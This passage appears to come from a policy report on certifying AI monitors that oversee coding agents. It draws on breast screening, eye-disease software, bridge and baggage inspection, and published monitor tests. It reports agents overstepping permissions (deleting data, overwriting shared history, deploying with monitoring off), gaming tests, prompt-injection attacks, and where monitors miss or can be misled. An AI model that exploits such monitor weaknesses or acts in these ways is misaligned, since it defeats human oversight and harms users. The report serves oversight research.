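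These figures measure overlap between reviews, not detection rates, because nobody knows every problem in each project. AI agents also did the matching between reviews, and the researchers who checked it judged 75% of the matches clearly correct and 7% wrong. Still, a company that replaced these human reviewers with any of the agents would have gained many bug reports and lost most of the criticism of the reasoning.

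A trial report should therefore list the human-only group separately, by type and severity of failure, and the certifier should set a limit on that group as well as on the overall difference. If the human-only failures are few and minor, the monitor can take over. If they are mostly of one type, the person can keep checking for that type and leave the rest to the monitor. Anthropic's trial produced six commands in the human-only group, and the company has not said what they were.

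## Where have machines already been accepted in place of human inspectors?

Machines have replaced human inspectors in a few fields, mostly for clearing harmless cases. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized software that checks the eyes of people with diabetes without a doctor looking at the images. Airports let machines clear checked bags. In Swedish breast screening, AI has taken over much of the second radiologist's work, but a radiologist still reads every image. Steel bridge inspection is the closest match to the crack tests described so far, but there a machine has been compared with human inspectors only on paper.

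### Cracks in steel bridges

Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, trained a neural network to find fatigue cracks in photographs from routine bridge inspections. Of 6,163 photographs, 239 showed marks on the steel that gave the crack's length, and the team kept those for the test. The fitted hit/miss curve, with length a in millimeters, is

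log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.890 + 0.858·log(a)

For human inspectors, they used two published curves. One comes from the hands-on inspection experiment by Campbell and colleagues:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −0.498 + 0.0194·a

The other comes from guidance on offshore structures by the standards company DNV GL, which based it partly on expert opinion:

p = 1 − 1 / (1 + (a/37.15)^0.954)

| Crack length | Machine | People (Campbell) | People (DNV GL) |
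| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 25 mm | 71% | 50% | 41% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 92% | 79% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 99.5% | 88% |
| a90 | 117 mm | 139 mm | 372 mm |

The machine does better than both human curves for cracks from about 6 to 150 mm. Above that, it does worse than Campbell's inspectors but still better than the DNV GL curve. Both ends of that range are uncertain. The upper end is beyond the longest crack in Campbell's experiment, which was about 137 mm. At the lower end, Campbell's formula is implausible because it gives inspectors a 38% chance of finding a crack of zero length.

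When two detection curves cross, the better inspector depends on which cracks the bridge has. Kompanets and colleagues simulated bridges with different mixtures of cracks and added up the crack length that each method missed. In a mixture averaging 37 mm, the machine missed 20% of the total length, compared with 34% for Campbell's inspectors and 43% on the DNV GL curve. In a mixture averaging 372 mm, the machine missed 3.7%, compared with 1.7% for Campbell's inspectors and 9.2% on the DNV GL curve. The same calculation would work for a monitor if we knew the mixture of failures that agents produce.

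The comparison has two serious weaknesses. First, inspectors had already found every crack in the test, because their marks were the only record of each crack's length. The human detection rate on these 239 photographs is therefore automatically 100%, and the test leaves out the cracks that people overlooked. As the Norwegian breast-screening data showed, leaving out such cases can make a machine look much better than it is.

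The inspectors' marks may also have helped the machine. They are visible in the photographs, and in some places inspectors had scraped off paint to expose the ends of the crack. Other marked photographs were available for training, so the network could have learned that marked steel usually has a crack. Researchers could test this by erasing the marks from the test photographs or drawing marks on sound steel.

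Second, the human curves come from other people looking at cracks that weren't in the photographs. Campbell's inspectors typically worked at arm's length, while the photographs were taken from half a meter to five meters away. If Campbell's cracks were fainter than the ones in the photographs, the machine's lead could disappear. The two human curves also disagree, so for cracks longer than 150 mm, whether the machine or the inspectors do better depends on the choice of baseline, much as it did with NASA's X-rays.

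The machine's own curve depends heavily on the camera. When the team added image resolution r, in pixels per millimeter, the formula became

log(p / (1 − p)) = −3.446 + 0.881·log(a) + 1.058·log(r)

This puts a90 at 20 mm for very sharp images (17 pixels per millimeter), 162 mm at 3 pixels per millimeter, and 372 mm at 1.5 pixels per millimeter. A certificate for this machine would have to specify the camera and its distance from the steel, just as a monitor's certificate has to specify what the monitor can read.

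False alarms are another problem. With the very low threshold the team set, the machine marked something that wasn't a crack in 20% of images. The team had no false-alarm rate for the human inspectors, so the curves may compare a machine that marks cracks readily with more cautious people. Kompanets and colleagues expect a person to remove the false alarms, and conclude that the machine and the inspectors work best together.

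### The second reader in breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI could replace one of the two radiologists. In the study, called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to call the woman back.

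Because the team knew who had flagged each case, they could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

| First readers | Women flagged | Women called back | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The team had set a non-inferiority margin of 15% fewer cancers, the gap in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists in earlier research. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0% to 9% more), and AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more), so both easily met the margin.

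Subtracting the rows shows that replacing the second radiologist with AI detected 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged and missed 8 that only the second radiologist had flagged. Replacing both radiologists would have detected the same 19 but missed 23. The total would have been nearly the same as with two radiologists, but the result would have changed for 42 women.

"AI alone" also involved a lot of human work. Two radiologists discussed each of the 3,162 cases that the AI flagged and dismissed nearly three-quarters of them. The AI would have made the final decision only for the women it did not flag.

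ScreenTrustCAD can't show how many cancers all three readers missed, because women whom no reader flagged had no further tests. Dembrower and colleagues therefore give only relative figures, not the sensitivity of any reader.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

A larger Swedish trial, MASAI, was designed to count missed cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the design. A computer randomly assigned each woman to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored every mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on the suspicious areas. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group required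 44% fewer readings than the ordinary group, 46,345 compared with 83,231.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. This rate measures misses better than the number of cancers detected does, because the later diagnosis does not depend on how the radiologist or the AI read the image. In addition, the number detected can rise because screening finds more slow-growing tumors that would never have caused trouble, while it still misses the dangerous ones.

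Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results, covering nearly 106,000 women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI-supported method narrowly passed, because the upper end of that range, 18% more interval cancers, was within the 20% the margin allowed.

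Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported fewer missed cancers with AI support (82) than without it (93), but chance could easily produce a gap that size (p = 0.41). The trial showed that screening with AI support is not much worse by this measure, but it didn't show that it is better.

AI looks better when judged by cancers detected at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, or about one fewer for every seven extra detections. The panel believes most of the extra detections helped the patients, because they were mostly small invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, since finding a tumor several years early can save a life,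 but a two-year follow-up is too short to confirm it.

The sensitivity figures have the same weakness. Gommers and colleagues report sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, both at 98.5% specificity. They calculate sensitivity as detected cancers divided by detected plus interval cancers. If the AI group had kept its extra detections but had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detections.

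Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure, because many were invisible or not yet there at the time of screening. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which 20% to 30% of them had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Suppose that a quarter of the 93 interval cancers in the ordinary group, about 23, were plain misses of this kind. The 20% margin would allow about 19 more interval cancers. If all of those were plain misses too, then plain misses, the part of the outcome that the reader controls, could rise by about 80% without failing the trial.

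Measured sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on about 116,000 British mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The AI's sensitivity was 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. Both figures are far below MASAI's, probably in part because a longer follow-up includes more cancers that nobody could have seen at screening.

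Testing screening software only on cancers that radiologists have already found can overstate how much an update improves it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the MASAI software. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) given the top score stayed at about 45%.

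A radiologist still reads every mammogram under the MASAI method, which many Swedish regions have begun to adopt. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, supports AI as a second reader but finds no adequate evidence for replacing the radiologist altogether. MASAI's final results came too late to be included in the review, but they don't change that conclusion, because the trial didn't test AI on its own.

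### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can prevent blindness. In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary doctor's office. No person has to look at the photographs. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the test in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

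*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the decision. IDx, which makes the software, paid for the trial and agreed with the FDA beforehand on targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Staff at ten clinics, none of whom had photographed eyes before, had four hours of training and then tested 900 people. The trial produced usable results for 819 of them.

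| | Target | Result | 95% interval | Had to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% or less |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% or less |

The last column matters most because the formal test required the whole interval for sensitivity to lie above 75%, rather than above the 85% target. The software caught 173 of 198 cases, so its estimated sensitivity was above the target, but a true sensitivity of 82% would also fit the data. To show at least 85% with the same confidence, it would have needed to catch about 180. A monitor's certificate that includes a target should state whether the estimate or the lower confidence bound has to reach it.

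The answer key was unusually strong. Certified photographers used a different camera to take a second set of pictures, which were three-dimensional and covered more than twice as much of the retina. They also scanned the retina's thickness. Three experienced readers at an independent center graded the photographs without knowing the software's result. In an earlier laboratory test, a nearly identical version had scored 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the laboratory's answer key, which experts had made from the same images that the software read. If the experts couldn't see the disease in those images, the software wasn't marked wrong for missing it. An answer key for a monitor will have the same fault if the people who make it read only the transcript.

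IDx also could not adjust the software during the trial, because another company locked it and kept IDx from accessing the results.

The trial did not compare the machine with human examiners. The FDA accepted a fixed standard, and the comparison with people comes from other studies, in which eye doctors using a handheld lens found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as they should, so the alternative to the machine was often no examination. That makes its 87% sensitivity easier to accept than if it replaced a careful specialist.

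The software caught 37 of the 38 cases in which the photographs showed a threat to the patient's sight, so 24 of its 25 misses were less serious. With this disease, unlike with AI failures, more severe cases are generally easier to see.

People kept several duties. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, requires doctors to refer patients who test positive and to retest or refer those who get no result. It restricts the software to one camera model and to adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, and warns that the software doesn't check for glaucoma. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of a later system that has followed the same route.

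### Explosives in checked bags

A bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, and two years later a US law introduced certification for explosives detectors. The first machine to pass, in 1994, was a type of CT scanner that measures the density of objects in a bag and raises an alarm by itself. The law requires a machine to detect, in realistic airline conditions, the types and amounts of explosive likely to cause catastrophic damage to an aircraft. Government testers use real explosives and follow procedures developed with outside scientists.

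The standard for machines that screen bags for explosives covers detection, false alarms and the number of bags per hour, so a manufacturer can't pass with a machine that is slow or prone to false alarms. The required detection and false-alarm rates and the amounts of explosive are secret, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the test is. As with IDx-DR, a machine has to meet a fixed standard rather than outperform a person.

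If a bag sets off the alarm, a security officer examines its image and, if necessary, has the bag opened. Other bags can go to the aircraft without anyone looking at their images.

Like the monitoring of AI agents, and unlike the medical precedents, this one involves adversaries. The secrecy exists because people hiding explosives want to defeat the machine. A public certificate for an AI monitor, with an a90 for each kind of failure, would likewise reveal the monitor's weaknesses to attackers, and a future agent might learn them from its training data.

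### What is missing for AI agents

The medical precedents had a fairly stable task, correct answers that didn't depend on the machine or the person it replaced, and some way to learn about misses later. Explosives detection also has independent correct answers, but it has almost no later outcomes to check, because attacks are so rare that a year without one is no evidence that the machines work.

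| | Does the task stay the same? | Independent answer key | Later outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast screening | Mostly | Biopsies | Interval cancers |
| Diabetic eye disease | Mostly, with one camera model | Reading center with better images | Later eye examinations |
| Explosives in bags | Partly, since attackers adapt | Explosives placed by testers | Almost none |
| AI agents | No | Seeded failures, some outcome tests | Only failures that do visible damage |

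Stability is the hardest condition to meet. Tumors look much the same from one year to the next, but Google's mammography system still needed a new threshold when British clinics tried it on live cases. The MASAI trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. Developers replace agents and their monitors within months, so by the end of a trial that long, both the certified monitor and the agents it watched would be out of use.

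A trial could measure later outcomes, at least for accidents. A company could randomly assign agent sessions to a human overseer or a monitor, let each decide alone, and count the deleted files, leaked passwords and outages discovered afterwards. These would be the equivalent of interval cancers, and many would be discovered within days. The trial would need many sessions, however. The MASAI breast-screening trial planned for 100,000 women, with nearly 2 interval cancers per 1,000. If 1 session in 10,000 led to damage noticed later, a trial of similar precision would need about 1.8 million sessions, with people checking half of them. At a minute each, that is 15,000 hours of work, which a large developer could pay for. But sabotage that an agent had hidden well might never be found, and the trial would count it as a success for whichever overseer let it through.

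In the medical cases, the next test can also catch some of what the machine missed, because the diseases usually develop slowly. Women in Sweden return for screening every 18 months to two years, and a patient with a negative result from IDx-DR should repeat the test after a year. An agent that wipes a database does all the harm at once, so a detection rate that is acceptable for a yearly eye test may be far too low for a monitor that approves commands.

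Finally, in all the accepted cases a person follows up on what the machine flags. This is practical for eye disease because 173 of the 238 people IDx-DR flagged in the trial had the disease. But if 1 agent action in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each harmful action it caught.

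## What have tests of AI monitors shown so far?

In published tests, AI monitors have caught from about 30% to more than 99% of failures, depending on the model, the kind of failure and how many false alarms the testers accepted. Most of these tests had no person judging the same cases, so at best they measure the monitor's performance without showing how it compares with a human's.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

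Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review, the Codex monitor, in April 2026. It caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection and 96.1% of the MonitoringBench trajectories. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved.

OpenAI reasonably used synthetic failures because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test on. But the harmless requests were real, so a monitor that could only tell synthetic text from real text would have scored well on both sets. Nothing suggests that Auto-review works this way, and OpenAI could rule it out by adding harmless synthetic cases.

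Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases, so the precision of these rates is unclear. A rate of 90.3% could come from 28 of 31 cases, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 98%, or from 903 of 1,000, with an interval of about 88% to 92%. OpenAI's human and automated attackers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, but the company gives no success rate for these attacks.

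The larger gap is that nobody showed the synthetic failures to any users, so the test doesn't show whether users would have caught more or fewer than 90.3% of the overeager actions.

The results also come from an old version of the monitor. The April version ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted. On August 5, OpenAI gave Auto-review safer default settings for models with strong hacking skills, according to *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026).

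### When the agent resists the attack by itself

An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested both Auto-review and Anthropic's auto mode in July 2026. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results. The testers wrote 72 scenarios with malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent would read, and ran each one 10 times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking private data or committing fraud.

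| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a monitor | With the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

The zero successes with auto mode provide almost no evidence of how well the monitor works, because Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack without it. If three models each faced all 720 attempts, the 0.09% success rate without auto mode is about 2 successes in 2,160, so a monitor that never blocked anything would have scored nearly as well. The sample of 72 scenarios is also small. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to have the same outcome, zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

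Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and it cut the number that succeeded from 137 to 42. That 69% reduction is well below the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test, but the two tests measured different things. OpenAI's covered three kinds of attack and measured whether the monitor denied a dangerous request. Trajectory Labs counted harm that the agent and monitor together failed to prevent, and many of its attacks came through a browser, where OpenAI's models did worse. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change them.

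A certificate for a monitor needs a test in which the agent attempts a harmful action. Otherwise, a well-behaved agent makes any monitor look good, and the monitor's rating may drop sharply with a different agent.

### Real mistakes by real agents

Anthropic's earlier test of auto mode, from March 2026, used 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted during real work at the company. It also used 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside and 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees' agents. (A tool call is a single action, such as running a command.)

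Auto mode works in two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The second stage can only remove flags, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
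| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

This is better evidence than most companies publish, because it gives misses and false alarms for the same monitor at two settings. It also shows how much synthetic cases can overstate a monitor's performance, since this one missed real cases at three times the rate. But the 17% miss rate is based on only about 9 misses in 52 cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%.

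The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out every dangerous action that nobody noticed. It also can't provide a fair human detection rate, because employees' refusals helped determine which actions were included.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, and the monitor might treat the vague request as permission. A useful measure of the size of a permission monitor's failure might therefore be how far the agent's action departed from the user's request. A severity scale alone would rate a clearly unauthorized deletion the same as an arguably authorized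 one.

Anthropic concluded at the time that auto mode was a big improvement for people who had turned off permission prompts, but arguably worse for those who carefully reviewed every action.

### Outside attacks and a second test set

Apollo Research then spent two weeks attacking auto mode by inserting failures into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another. Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. When Apollo tested it again, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7% across the two sets combined.

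The pooled figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the set that Apollo kept back is the fairer test. There, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of this set too, the new miss rate would be

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 8%

Most of the improvement seems to carry over to attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. But Anthropic doesn't give the false-alarm rates before and after the change, so we can't tell whether false alarms also rose. A stricter threshold could also have halved the misses. The extra information probably did help, since a monitor can distinguish a leak from an ordinary upload if it is told whether the code repository is public.

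Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Real failures could be easier to catch than these attacks, or harder in ways Apollo didn't think of.

Even the definition of a miss is debatable. Apollo Research asks whether a monitor should step in when the agent writes a risky change or only when it runs or publishes the change. If an agent writes a destructive script and tries to run it three steps later, a monitor that blocks the run prevents all of the harm, but a test that labels the writing as the failure records a miss. Testers have to decide which step counts before they score a monitor.

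### Harm in production sessions

Anthropic's data from real use look more like a comparison of monitor and human. In May and June 2026, the company took sessions flagged by its safety systems from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

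Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

This comparison is observational, because users chose their own mode. People who keep manual approval may do so because they work on important systems, where a mistake is more likely to reach severity 7, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. They may also be more careful, which would make it look better than it is.

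Comparing only flagged sessions could make auto mode look safer than manual approval even if the two were equally dangerous. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flag all 63 in each. If they flag 1,000 sessions in total under manual approval and 2,625 under auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode could easily get more flags, because its sessions tend to run longer and a session may be flagged for a dangerous command that the monitor blocked.

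Longer sessions could also bias the result against auto mode, because they give the agent more chances to do harm. Nobody can tell which bias is larger without the number of sessions in each mode, the flag rates and the session lengths.

Some of the harm in the manual sessions may also have come from commands that no person saw, because many users' own rules let some commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules. Such harm still counts against manual approval as a product setting, so the figures are relevant to Anthropic's choice of default. But they are weak evidence about whether a monitor judges a command better than a person who reads it. Randomly assigning sessions to the two modes and counting harm in all of them would remove most of these problems.

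Denial rates are even weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included at least one denial, and takes this as a sign that the monitor is useful. But if the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session of 26 calls, all harmless, still has about a 10% chance of at least one denial.

### Twenty-two models on the same cases

Company tests cover one monitor each, while *AutoMonitor-Bench* tested 22 models on its 3,010 paired cases. The misbehavior in these cases fell into three groups: safety and permission violations, answers swayed by a hint or someone's opinion, and attempts to pass a test without doing the task.

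Miss rates ranged from less than 10% to about 70%. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash had the lowest. Llama-3.1-70B had the third-lowest, but it also had one of the two highest false-alarm rates, so its low miss rate is not very impressive. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54).

When the prompt required the same models to quote evidence for their verdicts, they missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. The requirement did little to help them detect answers that a hint had swayed, perhaps because the hint's influence rarely shows in a single passage.

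The researchers also used the benchmark to test whether training on known failures prepares a monitor for new ones. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but its miss rate for code that gamed its tests rose from 49% to 86%. After training on all the available data, which contained no examples of such gaming, the miss rate for such code was still 70%. A developer who reported only the result for insecure code would hide how much worse the monitor had become at catching gaming.

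The benchmark is useful as evidence for a certificate because it separates the kinds of failure and reports both error rates. However, most of its cases are single answers rather than long records of an agent's work. It also doesn't grade severity, whereas Apollo Research's calibration study graded it from 1 to 10. Most of the models tested cost less than $10 per million output tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best monitors available in late 2026 perform.

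Some of the "harmless" labels are doubtful too. For one group of harmful requests, the researchers took pairs of chatbot replies in which people had marked the better one, and labeled the better replies harmless, though the better of two replies can still be harmful. Before any training, Qwen3-4B flagged 51% of these replies, and some of those flags may have been right.

### How hard the monitor looks

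A monitor's detection rate also depends on how much checking it does. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs written by another AI. Each brief had nine figures about three companies, and the defective briefs had one wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and Lijo limited the number of lookups.

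| Lookups allowed | Wrong figures caught |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 of 25 |
| 1 | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| 3 | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| 9 | 25 of 25 (100%) |

The kind of model and the kind of error stayed the same throughout, but the reviewer went from detecting none of the errors to detecting all of them. Without a lookup, the brief contained too little evidence to expose the error. The first lookup improved detection the most, because the reviewer chose the right line about twice as often as it would have by chance. With only 25 cases per row, even a score of 25 out of 25 shows only that the detection rate is at least 89%, with 95% confidence.

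In a second experiment, the reviewer decided how much to check. Its instructions counted each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. Checking all nine figures in a brief took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. In fact, 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) had one. When Lijo told the reviewer the true share, it caught all 12 errors. When Lijo told it that the share was 3%, it made no lookups for 29 of the briefs and caught only 3 errors.

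Warning the model to treat the 3% as unverified raised the number caught only to 5. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model noted that the figure was unverified but checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the error.

This resembles what happens to human inspectors when flaws are rare, but here the cause is arithmetic. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor weighs the same losses of time as before. A full check would take 27 minutes and save 0.06 minutes on average, so the monitor would skip it. Checking every action would save time overall only if each missed failure wasted more than about 4,500 hours of work. Accurately telling a monitor how rare failures are could therefore make it stop checking.

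Lijo tested one model on financial briefs, with a small number of errors and costs written into the prompt, so the exact rates won't carry over to coding agents, but the dependence on effort probably will. A certificate should state what the monitor may look up, how long it may reason and what its instructions include about the agent's reliability, because a company that later reduces any of these to save money has changed the monitor.

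### What agreement with employees leaves out

OpenAI says its internal monitor flagged every transcript that employees had reported, which is a detection rate of 100% on that set. The failures were real, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice, so the set leaves out failures that people missed. The set may also be small, and even catching 20 out of 20 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is at least 86%.

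Suppose agents produce 1,000 failures, of which 100 are obvious and 900 are well hidden. Employees report 20 of the obvious ones and none of the hidden ones. The monitor catches all the obvious failures and 30% of the hidden ones, so it flags 100% of what employees reported but only 37% of all failures. The other 630 go unrecorded, and more employee reports of the same kind would not reveal them. Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers found a similar overlap between what people and the monitor missed, since people were especially unlikely to stop the commands that the monitor let through.

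The agreement does rule out one thing. A monitor that missed many of the employees' reports would clearly be unfit to replace them.

### From flag to response

Catching a failure takes more than a flag when the monitor works as a filter. A monitor has to read the transcript and flag it, later filters have to pass it on, and a person has to recognize the problem. The chance that all of this happens is the end-to-end detection rate. With invented figures:

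| Step | Share that passes this step | Share of all failures remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A monitor reads the transcript | 90% | 90% |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 72% |
| The filters send it to a person | 70% | 50% |
| The person escalates it | 90% | 45% |

None of the four steps looks terrible on its own, but together they miss more than half of the failures. A company that published only the second row could report a detection rate of 80%.

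GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person. The filters between the monitors and the human readers matter a great deal, because people read only about 50 flagged transcripts a week. If 500 of a week's flags were real, at least 90% would go unread even if the filters worked perfectly.

Testing each step separately can also give the wrong answer. The rates multiply correctly only if each one is measured on the failures that the previous step passed on. If testers measure human reviewers on blatant cases, the rate in the last row will be too high for the subtler cases that a good monitor sends them.

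Coverage needs the same care, because a monitor might read 99% of all transcripts and still miss half of the serious failures if those are concentrated in the 1% it doesn't read. Pistillo and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. After the break-ins during its security evaluations, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, which implies that its coverage had gaps.

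Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose a planted-failure test that would measure the whole monitoring chain at once. The last steps, including human review, are the least tested. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its human review or the AI summaries that reviewers rely on, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Apollo sells monitoring tools and would presumably gain if the test were required, but the gap in testing it describes is real.

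A test of this kind needs only about 100 planted failures to measure an end-to-end rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. But based on the figures in the table, around 50 of them would reach human reviewers, which is a week's reading at Anthropic. Planting five a week would disrupt the reviewers' work less and keep them from expecting planted failures, but the test would take about five months.

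### How long detection takes

Pistillo and colleagues propose delay as a second measure, divided into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another 2.5 hours. Almost 90% of the delay came after most tests would have recorded a success.

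Other failures take far longer to detect. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, its earliest break-in happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

An average delay can mislead because it includes only the failures that someone eventually found. Until July, the April incident would have been missing from Anthropic's average. If the hardest failures to catch were also the slowest to detect, a monitor that stopped catching them could seem to get faster.

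A safer measure is the share of all planted failures that the company stops within a given time. If the company catches 50 out of 100 but stops only 30 of them within an hour, the one-hour detection rate is 30%. The right time limit depends on the failure. An hour may be enough when an agent is slowly copying a large set of files, but deleting a database takes seconds, so only a monitor that blocks the command before it runs is worth certifying for that failure.

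## Who could grant such a certificate, and when would it lapse?

An independent body would have to grant the certificate, using test cases that the developer has never seen. The certificate would lapse when someone changed the monitor, the agents it watches or the way they work together. Nuclear power plants have had a system like this since the 1990s, and most of its parts have an equivalent for AI.

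### How the nuclear industry qualifies an inspection

Inspectors use ultrasound to look for cracks in a nuclear plant's pipes and reactor vessel. Early American rules prescribed in detail how to calibrate the equipment and scan each weld, but inspectors who followed them still missed cracks that were leaking. A national laboratory wrote a better procedure and trained teams to use it, but blind tests showed little improvement. The industry then switched from prescribing the method to testing the result. The new rules, first published in 1989, are Appendix VIII to Section XI of the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes this history.

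Appendix VIII covers the procedure, the equipment and the person. The procedure must find every flaw in a blind test, which in practice contains at least 30 flaws and sometimes nearly 100. The procedure also specifies the equipment, down to the maximum cable length and number of connectors. Each inspector then takes a much smaller test, with a pass mark that depends on the number of flaws. The table shows how likely inspectors of different ability are to pass.

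| Pass mark | Finds 50% of flaws | Finds 70% | Finds 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 17% | 77% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| 14 of 20 | 6% | 61% | over 99.9% |

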